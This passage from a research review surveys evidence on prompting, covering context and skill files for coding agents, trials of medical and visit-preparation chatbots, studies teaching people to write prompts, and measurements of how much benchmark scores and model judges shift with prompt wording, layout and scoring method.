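| GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points and the model-written files lowered it by about 2, but neither change is statistically significant. If the developers' files had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 21% of the time. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used set of problems from popular projects, model-written files lowered success by half a point. Later papers often cite the first version of this study, which read more negatively. The latest version supports the claim that context files made no detectable difference to success, but not the claim that they do harm.

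Context files raised costs by 20 to 23% when a model wrote them and by about 19% when developers did, because the agents ran more tests, read more files and reasoned longer. The agents followed the files' instructions. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Most of the model-written files included overviews of the project's folders, but these didn't help the agents reach the relevant code sooner.

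In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller ablation with Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (GPT-5.5), covering 17 tasks from three Python projects and 288 scored runs. The agent had no context file, the whole file in its prompt, or a set of reference pages it could consult when it chose. Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs, respectively, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%.

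With so few tasks, the lack of a clear effect is weak evidence that there is none. Khatri calculates that the design would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, so it could easily miss a gain the size of the 11.6 points for software engineering in SkillsBench. The failed runs are more informative. Khatri examined cases where the code failed only a few tests and found mistakes of design or logic. In one, the agent retried a request after a login token had expired, but the task required refreshing the token before it expired. None of the failures came from a missing fact about the project that a context file could have supplied.

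Context files might do little as a whole even if some parts help and others get in the way, so Gloaguen and colleagues removed the overview, the tool instructions or the testing instructions from model-written files. None of the removals significantly changed GPT-5.2's success, but removing the testing instructions cut costs by 21% on the newer tasks and 16% on SWE-bench.

Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, tested all 31 combinations of five kinds of instruction. Agents had to rebuild five small Python libraries using only a context file, which a model had written after studying the original code. Adding more kinds of instruction did not reliably help. Gemma 4 never produced a library that passed all the original tests, and GPT-5.4 did so 13% of the time. GPT-5.4 succeeded most often when the file included steps for rebuilding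 the library, but that was 13 times out of 80 (16.25%), against 10 out of 80 for the next-best kind of instruction. The reported percentages also work out to 5 successes in 80 for files with implementation details and about 15 in 75 for files without them. This hints that such details can hurt, but each combination was run only once per library, and one or two easy libraries could produce the whole pattern.

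### Why the results differ

The conflicting results for skill files and context files probably depend less on format than on what a file contains, how well it matches the task, and what the agent could have found without it. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested skill files on real software engineering tasks in 3,920 paired runs, and only a few of the files helped, so skill files can help as little as context files do.

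The results depend a good deal on whether the files supply knowledge the model lacks. The natural-science files in *SkillsBench* contained specialised methods and produced the largest gains, while Khatri's agents failed for lack of skill, which the context files didn't provide. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, the few helpful files supplied procedures that the agent would otherwise have left out, and produced gains of up to 17.7 points.

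A skill file can also help by specifying one of several methods that the model already knows. GPT-5.5 has almost certainly met the Log-Pearson distribution in training, but agents failed to choose it. *Agent Skill Evolution* cites an analysis in which skill files acted mainly as anchors for a procedure in 65.7% of cases and as a source of new knowledge in only 4.5%. This role is closer to the theory in which examples identify a task than to the theory of missing facts. It suggests that models may need fewer such files as they get better at choosing methods, though they would still need the treasurer's fact about the sports hall.

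The trials differed in how well the files fit the tasks. SkillsBench paired each task with files chosen for it and dropped tasks where the files made no difference. A context file has to serve every task in a project, so most of its text is irrelevant to any particular bug. Poor fit can also make results worse. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) describes the losses in *SWE-Skills-Bench* as cases where a skill file conflicted with the project around it. In Yang's tests, the losses were mostly on easy early tasks, and a file that worked well for one model was often not among the best for another.

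To check their benchmark, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite SWE-bench's task descriptions to include clear steps to reproduce the problem, the expected behaviour and a specification. Without any context file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. Adding a context file to either the original or the rewritten descriptions changed success by between −4 and +2 points. The model that rewrote the descriptions had seen the correct fix, and may have passed on hints despite instructions not to. Even so, gains of 14 to 17 points suggest that describing the task helps far more than describing the project in a context file.

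Context files can also be wrong about the code they describe. Ghimire and Damian checked context files from 3,346 open-source projects and estimate that only about 2.2% of the folder and file locations were actually wrong. But of 184 rules about which parts of the code may use which others, 18% were already broken when they were written. Many of these rules described the design a team wanted rather than the one it had, so an agent's instructions would contradict the code.

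An agent that can search a project doesn't need a summary of it. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting the projects' other documentation after a model had written the context file. The model-written files then improved success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the ones developers had written. When the documentation was in place, the model-written files mostly repeated what the agent could already read.

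Some facts are available to an agent but slow to find. One context file in Khatri's study included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per task. With the file in its prompt, the average fell to 2.44 and the work took about 23% less time. This comes from five tasks in one project, and Khatri noticed the difference only afterwards, but it shows how a file can be useful without changing whether the agent succeeds.

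Of the three reasons, fit probably accounts for most of the gap. Even with all other documentation removed, the benefit of context files reached only 2.7%, while skill files added 11.6 points on software tasks in SkillsBench. The selection of tasks also explains why skill files for software did well in one benchmark and poorly in another. Missing knowledge doesn't explain that, although it does explain the difference between fields.

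For the treasurer, this means keeping her standing file short. The agent can see which folder holds the receipts and what the columns in the bank statement are, so the file can leave those out and cover what the agent can't see, such as that one transfer covers several visits to the sports hall or that the auditor doesn't care about a two-day delay.

### Having a procedure and following it

Even with expert files, the best configuration in SkillsBench failed about a third of the time. Agents usually found and opened the right file, so many failures happened after that step. An instruction to use a particular tool is easy to follow, but with a procedure written for a class of tasks, the agent must work out which branch applies, what input each step needs and how to tell whether it worked.

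Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Think with Skills*, tried to close this gap with the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Before acting, the model had to turn the skill file into pseudocode, an outline that looks like a program but that no computer runs. The outline listed numbered steps with their inputs and outputs, the conditions for taking each branch, and a check for each result. The model then followed the outline and revised any step whose check failed. The skill files were the same in all four versions of the test:

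| How the model used the skill files | Success on SkillsBench |
|---|---|
| Directly | 35.0% |
| With a prompt asking for a pseudocode plan first | 45.0% |
| After training on successful examples of planning and acting | 60.0% |
| After further training by trial and reward | 62.0% |

The model had the same expert knowledge at 35% as at 62%. What changed was its ability to use it.

The 10-point gain from the prompt is the clearest evidence, because only the prompt changed. The gain from training is harder to interpret. The training examples were successful runs by DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model that scored 61.7% in the same harness, so Qwen may have learned general agent skills as well as the habit of planning. Zhou and colleagues did not train a version on the same runs with the plans removed. They did exclude SkillsBench's own skill files from the training material, so the model hadn't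 simply memorised those procedures.

A stronger model may already make such a plan in its own reasoning, so asking for one may add little, but asking takes the treasurer almost no effort. Before the agent matches any receipts, she can have it write out how her five steps apply to this quarter's files, including when it will look for a combined payment and what it will do if the count doesn't come to 40. She can then correct the plan if it has the agent comparing dates exactly.

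## Studies of how people write prompts

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers who knew what each task required wrote the prompts. The treasurer knows that one transfer pays for several visits to the sports hall, but she may not realise she should mention it. She benefits from a complete prompt only if she can write one or the chatbot asks her for the missing facts.

### People who had read the whole case

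In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a model performs when ordinary people prompt it. Their Oxford-led trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but it ran in the late summer and autumn of 2024, using models from that time.

The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each played the patient in one or two of ten written cases. In one case, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they considered relevant and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

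When the researchers gave the models the full case and the same questions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. Participants using those models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

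| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentions one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Some of the loss came from information people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message contained only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones case never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described the same terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

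The rest of the loss came after the model had answered. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. A more complete prompt would not have directly improved their choices, but it might have produced a shorter and more accurate list.

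The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates the problem a little. One match was enough to count as correct, so a model that listed several conditions had more chances than a participant who listed one. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act as patients, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully. But they had read an account that contained every relevant symptom, which real patients never get. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the participants did.

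The trial can show that ordinary users don't get the benefit of much of a model's ability, but it did not test whether a template, a lesson or any other help with prompts would change that.

### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

Doctors don't expect patients to arrive with a complete description. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot can also take a history if its standing instructions tell it to ask for one.

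No one seems to have directly repeated the Oxford trial with newer models. The closest follow-up is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger trial at Google. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot with different standing instructions. The basic version only had to stay on health topics and list possible diagnoses, so the user decided what to mention. Two versions worked through the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when the pain began and what makes it worse. The other two had to keep asking questions but could choose which ones.

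The researchers then compared the chatbot's top five diagnoses with the one the person had received from a health professional. The four versions that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the basic one, and each was individually more accurate. The versions with medical-school questions were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A user who writes a poor first message can therefore get a good answer if someone else has written good standing instructions.

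This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Laban and colleagues that models do worse when they receive a task in pieces. In their experiments, the model had all the facts by the end, whereas Fitbit users who weren't asked about a symptom might never have mentioned it, which is worse than mentioning it late. One of the Google versions gave a provisional list of diagnoses at every turn, much like the early answers that Laban and colleagues associated with failure, and it still did better than the basic version.

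Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those reports may have been wrong. The trial also scored the chatbot's list, not what the person concluded from it, so it addresses only the first loss in the Oxford trial.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, came closer to measuring what users gained from the conversation. They randomly assigned people preparing for a doctor's appointment to one of three chatbots, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control chatbot had minimal instructions. The other two followed a written workflow of gathering background, explaining what to expect, giving health information, suggesting questions for the doctor, and summarising. The analysis covers 802 adults and 866 conversations.

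| Share with a positive rating | Minimal instructions | Written workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: preparation was comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians: fitted the patient's situation | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Users: felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Users: knew what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |

The ratings in the first row are biased toward the workflow, because the clinicians rated the same five stages that the workflow told the chatbot to carry out. The users' ratings don't have that problem, but they measure a feeling, and they were not significantly correlated with the clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. Users answered the follow-up survey two weeks later for only 95 conversations, 22 of them with the control chatbot, which is too few to show much about the appointments.

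The treasurer could do this simply by ending her request with a sentence asking the chatbot to question her about anything it needs before it starts matching. That would give the sports hall a chance to come up, though neither trial tested bookkeeping, or a request typed by the user instead of standing instructions from the developer.

### Teaching people to write better prompts

An early study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) looked at how people without AI expertise write prompts. *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026) reports their finding that these people often explored by trial and error and did not systematically work out why an interaction had failed. *PEDAL* (2026) quotes their description of this behaviour as "opportunistic rather than systematic". Models have changed a great deal since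 then and now interpret clumsy wording correctly far more often, but they still lack information that the user leaves out.

It is also easier to notice that an answer is bad than to say what would make it good. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who dislikes that a chatbot didn't introduce itself. The useful instruction is to introduce itself at the start and explain what it can help with. Similarly, "there are too many discrepancies here" is much less informative to the treasurer's chatbot than "ignore delays of up to three days".

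They built a 40-minute course around this skill. Learners described a game or a writing assistant as fully as they could, and a tutor pointed out requirements they had missed or left vague. If a learner wrote only that keys should move the pieces in Tetris, for example, the tutor could show a faulty version in which pieces moved upwards. A randomised experiment compared the course with an ordinary prompting tutorial followed by practice in ChatGPT, which is a demanding control because both groups spent the time on prompting. In earlier pilot tests, novices scored 28% on average on such tasks, while experts got full marks.

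Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, tested a lesson short enough for one class. They randomised 15 sessions, attended mostly by first-year engineering students, to a 45-minute lesson on either prompting or reading code. The prompting lesson gave students a template with slots for the input, the output, the transformation between them and a worked example. In each test, students saw sample inputs and outputs of a function and had to describe it well enough for a model to write it.

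Among the 55 students in the analysis, scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and 1.1 points after the other lesson. The estimated difference was about three-quarters of a problem out of eight, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 1.53, so it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The prompting lesson probably helped a little, but some of the difference may come from practice with the test format, which only the prompting group had.

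Students' confidence rose much more than their skill. Those who had learned prompting rated their own ability 35.4 points higher afterwards, on a scale converted to 100 points. But those who had only read code also rated themselves 21.9 points higher, though their scores had barely changed. This is a reason to be wary of evaluations that rely on learners' opinions. *Prompt Coach* (2026), for instance, asked professional developers after an hour of tutoring whether they believed their new prompts could produce better code.

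Whether such gains last is unknown. Tran and colleagues gave their final test straight after the lesson, and Ma and colleagues fitted the tests and the training into 90 minutes.

In a longer trial outside medicine, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices either to the internet alone or to the internet plus language models and training in using them. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to eight weeks. Even with that much time and the training, the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. The trial can't separate the effect of the training from that of the models, and laboratory work needs practical skill that a prompt can't supply.

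A tool might make up for what the training leaves out. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes one that interviews the user and then writes the prompt. With its help, prompts contained 91% of the recommended elements, up from 42%, and users needed one turn to get a satisfactory answer instead of between one and twelve. But only four people took part, and the tool's builders had also written the list of elements. The paper's argument about automatic prompt improvers, which rewrite a request without asking the user anything, is more valuable. These programs can reword, expand and reorder what the user typed, but any constraint they add that the user never stated is a guess.

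### What conversation logs can show

Laban and colleagues cite Herlihy and colleagues' (2024) analysis of chatbot logs as evidence that people often underspecify their requests. Sankar and colleagues list the usual problems: missing context, missing technical requirements, vague instructions, and several issues mixed in one message.

It is hard to turn this into a reliable percentage because logs don't record what the user wanted. "Match these receipts to the bank statement" might be a complete request from a club treasurer whose payments all clear the same day, but a badly incomplete one from a treasurer whose payments don't. Someone reading the log would have to guess which it was.

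Logs are also a poor way to find out whether detail helps. Suppose a company finds that detailed prompts lead to good answers more often than short ones. The people who write detailed prompts may also be better at choosing tasks that a model can do and at spotting mistakes. In this invented example, detail has no effect at all, because skilled users succeed 80% of the time and inexperienced users 50%, whatever they type:

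| | Detailed prompts | Short prompts |
|---|---|---|
| From skilled users | 800 | 200 |
| From inexperienced users | 200 | 800 |
| Overall success | 74% | 56% |

The 18-point difference comes entirely from who wrote the prompts. Students in the trial by Tran and colleagues also differed in skill. Those with one standard deviation more programming experience solved 0.56 more problems on average, slightly less than the estimated effect of the lesson.

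Differences between tasks can bias comparisons of long and short prompts in either direction. People may write long prompts for jobs they understand well, which would make detail look more useful than it is. They may also write them for the hardest jobs, or after a short prompt has failed, which would hide a real benefit. Comparing prompts of different lengths from the same person on similar tasks removes some of this bias, but only randomly assigning the prompt, as the Google trials did, removes all of it.

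### Developers' guides and company reports

Companies that make models see far more prompts than any academic, so their advice deserves some attention. It is weaker evidence than a trial because readers can't see what it is based on, and because the companies are explaining how to get good results from their own products.

Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend stating the purpose of a task, and Anthropic thinks this works particularly well with newer models. Anthropic's 2025 guide suggests starting with one example and adding more only if the output still falls short. It also warns that recent Claude models are very sensitive to an example's details. This advice is consistent with the experiments in which examples taught formats and private conventions but did little for ordinary maths.

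The two companies differ more over whether to specify steps, which OpenAI would mostly leave to the model. Anthropic generally prefers its built-in extended thinking to asking the model to reason in the prompt, but considers the two complementary on complex tasks. It also recommends splitting difficult work into a chain of prompts, which it says "often dramatically improves accuracy". The guide gives no figures to support this, and the experiments on pipelines had much more mixed results. One of the guide's examples uses a second prompt to check a summary of a medical paper for accuracy, which works only if the model still has the paper in its context.

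Sankar and colleagues reviewed prompting guidelines from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, whose general advice is a five-step approach. The recommendations overlapped enough for them to merge into a single list of 18 elements, but they criticise the frameworks as generic checklists that adapt to neither the model nor the task. Google's researchers did test particular standing instructions in the two randomised health trials. The results support having a chatbot interview its users, but they are not evidence for the five steps.

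Company case reports give figures, but they usually don't compare one prompt structure with another. *A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (Dhingra, Menon and Antony, 2026) describes a project at an Australian wholesaler where staff used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to write 15 technical specifications. They used six stages of prompts, and people checked the work between stages. The time needed fell from 793 hours to 300, although four of the 15 original times were experts' estimates. The time saved was 70.6% on the simplest documents and 58.9% on the most complex, and reviewers rated accuracy at 91% and 62.5% respectively.

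Those 493 hours are the time saved by writing with a model instead of without one. The team first tried a single comprehensive prompt but dropped it because the drafts were generic and skipped sections. Every figure in the report comes from the staged version, which also gave the model a template, company standards and earlier specifications as examples. A single prompt with the same material might have saved most of that time.

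*PRAISE* (Qidwai, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compares a pipeline with one direct prompt. The pipeline uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to find facts in customer reviews that a seller's product description omits or contradicts. It reads each review in a separate call, checks the facts against the description in another, and then groups them. The pipeline did better on nearly every measure, particularly at sorting facts into the right category and leaving out opinions. This is plausible, since most reviews can be read without the others and each comparison still includes the seller's description. However, the same researchers wrote both the pipeline and the single prompt, and they had much less reason to improve the prompt.

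## Measurements of how much scores vary with the prompt

A carefully written direct prompt is one of many ways to ask for the same thing. The treasurer could ask the chatbot to "match these receipts to the bank statement" or to "compare the receipts with the bank statement". She could put the statement before the receipts, or leave blank lines between them. Unlike her sentence about late card payments, these choices give the chatbot no new information, so ideally they wouldn't change its report. Sometimes they do, and researchers need to know by how much before they credit a gain to a worked example or a list of steps.

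### Mean, best case, worst case and spread

To measure this variation, researchers run the same test with several equivalent prompts. Suppose models A and B get these scores on three of them:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean | Best case | Worst case | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 74 | 62 | 68.7 | 74 | 62 | 12 |
| Model B | 68 | 69 | 68 | 68.3 | 69 | 68 | 1 |

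The mean is the expected score for a prompt picked at random from the set. The spread is the gap between the highest score (the best case) and the lowest (the worst case). Many researchers instead measure spread with the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the mean. The standard deviation is 5.0 for A and 0.5 for B.

The two models have nearly the same mean score, but A leads by 5 points on the best prompt and B leads by 6 on the worst. A researcher who tried only one prompt would report a lead of 2 or 5 points for A, or 6 points for B, depending on the prompt.

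The gap between the best and worst scores can only widen or stay the same as more prompts are tried, so a gap measured over 3 prompts isn't comparable with one measured over 40. Means and standard deviations don't have this problem.

### Layout and wording in older models

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of few-shot prompts. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between layouts. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate this variation. A layout's performance on one model also poorly predicted its performance on another, so a test that uses the same layout for every model can still favour some of them. They propose FormatSpread, which tests a sample of plausible layouts and reports the range of scores.

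Paraphrasing the instructions also changed models' scores and ranking in *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), which recommends testing with many versions of each instruction.

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, put the same content into plain text, Markdown, JSON or YAML. These are some of the best and worst results for three OpenAI models from 2023:

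| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 (32k version) | GPT-4 (1106 preview) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | JSON 59.7, Markdown 50.0 | Markdown 81.3, JSON 77.8 | Markdown 81.2, JSON 73.9 |
| HumanEval, Python functions | JSON 59.8, plain text 40.2 | Plain text 76.2, JSON 22.0 | Markdown 86.6, plain text 82.9 |
| Translating Java into C# | JSON 78.4, plain text 66.5 | Markdown 74.2, plain text 67.2 | Markdown 77.0, plain text 68.2 |

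On MMLU, the best format for GPT-3.5 was the worst for both versions of GPT-4. He et al. conclude that larger models are less sensitive to format, which is mostly right. Across all seven tests, the average gap between the best and worst formats was 11.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 6.9 for the GPT-4 preview. The gap was 12.8 for the 32k version of GPT-4, but only because of a sharp drop in its score on HumanEval with JSON. Across the other six tests, it averaged 5.9.

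### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models still have this weakness. It altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests in ways that should not change the right answer. In a check of the riskiest alterations, 99.8% of the altered questions kept the information needed to answer them. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

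The table shows how many percentage points scores dropped with the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six tests. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original score | Typos, spacing and missing words | Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the question | Added persona, emotional appeal or explanation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
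| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

By default, each word had a 50% chance of being altered, which produces far more typos than most people make, so the first column of drops is closer to a stress test than to normal use. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 for reasoning reduced its average drop across three of the word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

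Paraphrase is the most relevant change for judging prompt structure, because anyone who adds a definition or a procedure also has to choose words for it. Paraphrasing the questions lowered most models' scores very little. The exception was GPT-5, whose score fell by 5.7 points, but the drop varied greatly between tests (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.4). Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model wrote these paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising their wording.

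These numbers give a rough scale for the earlier ablations, although the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The full codebook in Çelebi and Penczynski's experiment raised GPT 5.4's score on the voting game by 34 points, far more than a change of wording is likely to produce. The one-point gain that GPT-5.5 got from a richer prompt about word senses might have disappeared with different wording.

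### Rankings and variance

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. The rankings changed less than this figure suggests, because swapping two neighbours is enough to count. One such swap would still leave a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94 (identical rankings have a correlation of 1). With no examples in the prompt, the average correlation with the original ranking was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, 0.67 for quotation marks around the question, and 0.63 for blank lines. The quotation marks cut Qwen3-8B's average score from 78.5% to 62.0%, putting it below the smaller Qwen3-4B, which fell from 75.7% to 68.5%.

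Romanou and colleagues also report that such changes account for up to about half of a model's performance variance. To get this figure, they count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, then split the variance in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The part between questions is high when a model always gets some questions right and others wrong. The part within a question is high when the wording decides whether the model gets it right. In this invented example, a model answers four questions, each worded in four ways:

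| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

The total variance is 0.25. The variance within a question is 0.25 for questions 2 and 3 and zero for the others, so it averages 0.125. The brittleness score is this average divided by the total variance, or 50%, even though all four wordings produce the same overall score. "Half of the variance" therefore means that many individual answers flip when the wording changes, but the flips may largely cancel out in the overall score.

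The share was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt once and could not separate the effect of wording from random differences between runs. The shares also depend on which changes the researchers chose, and milder typos would have lowered them.

### Picking the prompt that wins

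A researcher who can choose among equivalent prompts can also influence which model ranks first. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured this in *One prompt is not enough* with six small embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. These models take a short instruction describing the task. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tried about 40 instructions on each of 11 datasets.

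Any of the six models could rank first if it had its best instructions and the others had their worst, even bge-small, which ranked last with the default instructions. No public leaderboard works this way, since developers can set only their own model's instructions. But a research paper can come close when the same people write the prompts for their own method and for the methods they compare it with. In a milder test, bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it had its best instructions and the others kept their defaults.

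For most of the models, the published score was higher than the median of the scores that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen obtained. They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the most favourable. A developer may do this unintentionally by publishing the score from whichever instruction worked best during development.

Strong models usually still outscore weak ones when the prompt changes. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had 15 models summarise 850 EU legal documents with three prompts: a generic one, one that added a role and some context, and one that asked for four specific sections. The typical model's overall score varied by only 0.034 across the prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. The variation was this small even though the prompts differed in information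 as well as wording, which would probably affect scores more than paraphrasing alone.

The rankings agreed with an average Kendall's tau of 0.68, so about 84% of model pairs kept the same order. Some models moved up to seven places, but mostly in the middle of the table, where a difference in score of 0.01 or 0.02 can move a model several places.

The most specific prompt scored highest on average, at 0.694 compared with 0.673 for the generic one. The structure may have helped, especially as the four sections followed the format of the reference summaries. But Dalerci and colleagues tested only one wording at each level of detail, so they can't show how much of the 0.021 difference came from the added detail rather than the wording.

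### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Some of the variation may come from how researchers mark the answers, and *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity does. Software that looks for an exact phrase marks a correct answer wrong when the model words it differently. Another common method compares the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, without checking what it would write. A new prompt can therefore change the form of the answer, and so the score, without changing whether the model can get the answer right.

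Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when its answer was taken to be the option it gave the highest probability. When another language model judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

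Stable rankings do not always require a model judge. On MATH, where software checked whether two expressions were mathematically equivalent, the rankings were already as stable as with the judge.

The objection probably applies to some of the other results too. He et al. report that GPT-3.5 gave identical MMLU responses with Markdown and JSON only 16% of the time. Its accuracy was about 50% with one format and 60% with the other, so even if the two sets of answers had been unrelated, both would have been correct about 30% of the time. The other 84% therefore probably includes many cases where the model chose the same option but expressed it differently.

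The scoring software in *Brittlebench* accepted only answers placed inside a special tag. With worked examples in the prompt and quotation marks around the question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, well below the score expected from random guessing on multiple-choice questions. The software probably could not read many of its answers. A user might still have understood them, but a program that relied on the tag would have failed, so whether the low score is an artefact depends on who or what uses the answer.

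But better scoring does not remove all the variation. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for only 73% of the questions, and for 52% of the difficult science questions from GPQA. For the rest, whether the model was right depended on the template. Total scores can still be stable because gains on some questions offset losses on others, as in the four-question example, where every wording scored 50%. Misread answers cannot explain the variation in the embedding study either, since those models produce numbers rather than written answers.

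In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) converted the answers of four model families to standard labels before comparing them. For each question, they measured the share of prompt versions that produced the most common answer. This share averaged 0.91 for paraphrases and 0.81 for layout changes. Answers to opinion questions were less stable than answers to factual ones, especially when the layout changed (0.74 for opinion questions, 0.87 for factual ones).

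The paper's most striking figure, 0.41 for reordered answer options, is harder to trust. The paper explains how replacement labels were converted back to the original options, but describes no such step for reordered options. If the comparison used letters, a model that always chose the right option would appear inconsistent whenever that option changed letter, such as from A to C.

### Judges are sensitive too

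A model judge also has a prompt. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two equivalent instructions. They sent each instruction twice, so that they could subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency:

effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical requests

Rewording lowered agreement by 18 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, by 6 points when they decided whether a statement was true, and by 3 to 5 points when they chose the better of two texts. Only the losses on coherence and truth were clearly larger than a 2-point threshold once the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company.

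Smaller tests also found effects, though less consistent ones. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts led to the same majority verdict on 8 of 10 questions for one judge and 7 of 10 for another. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that prompt format moved the judge's agreement score by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and model, though the size of the effect varied by pairing.

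The sensitivity of judges doesn't invalidate the result on ARC-Challenge. Hua and colleagues gave the judge the correct answer and the same instructions for all 12 templates, and they got nearly the same results with a second judge. Matching an answer to a known solution is also much easier than rating coherence. Sensitivity is a bigger concern for essays and summaries, where there is no answer key and experiments on prompt structure often depend on a judge's preferences.

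### Accessibility profiles

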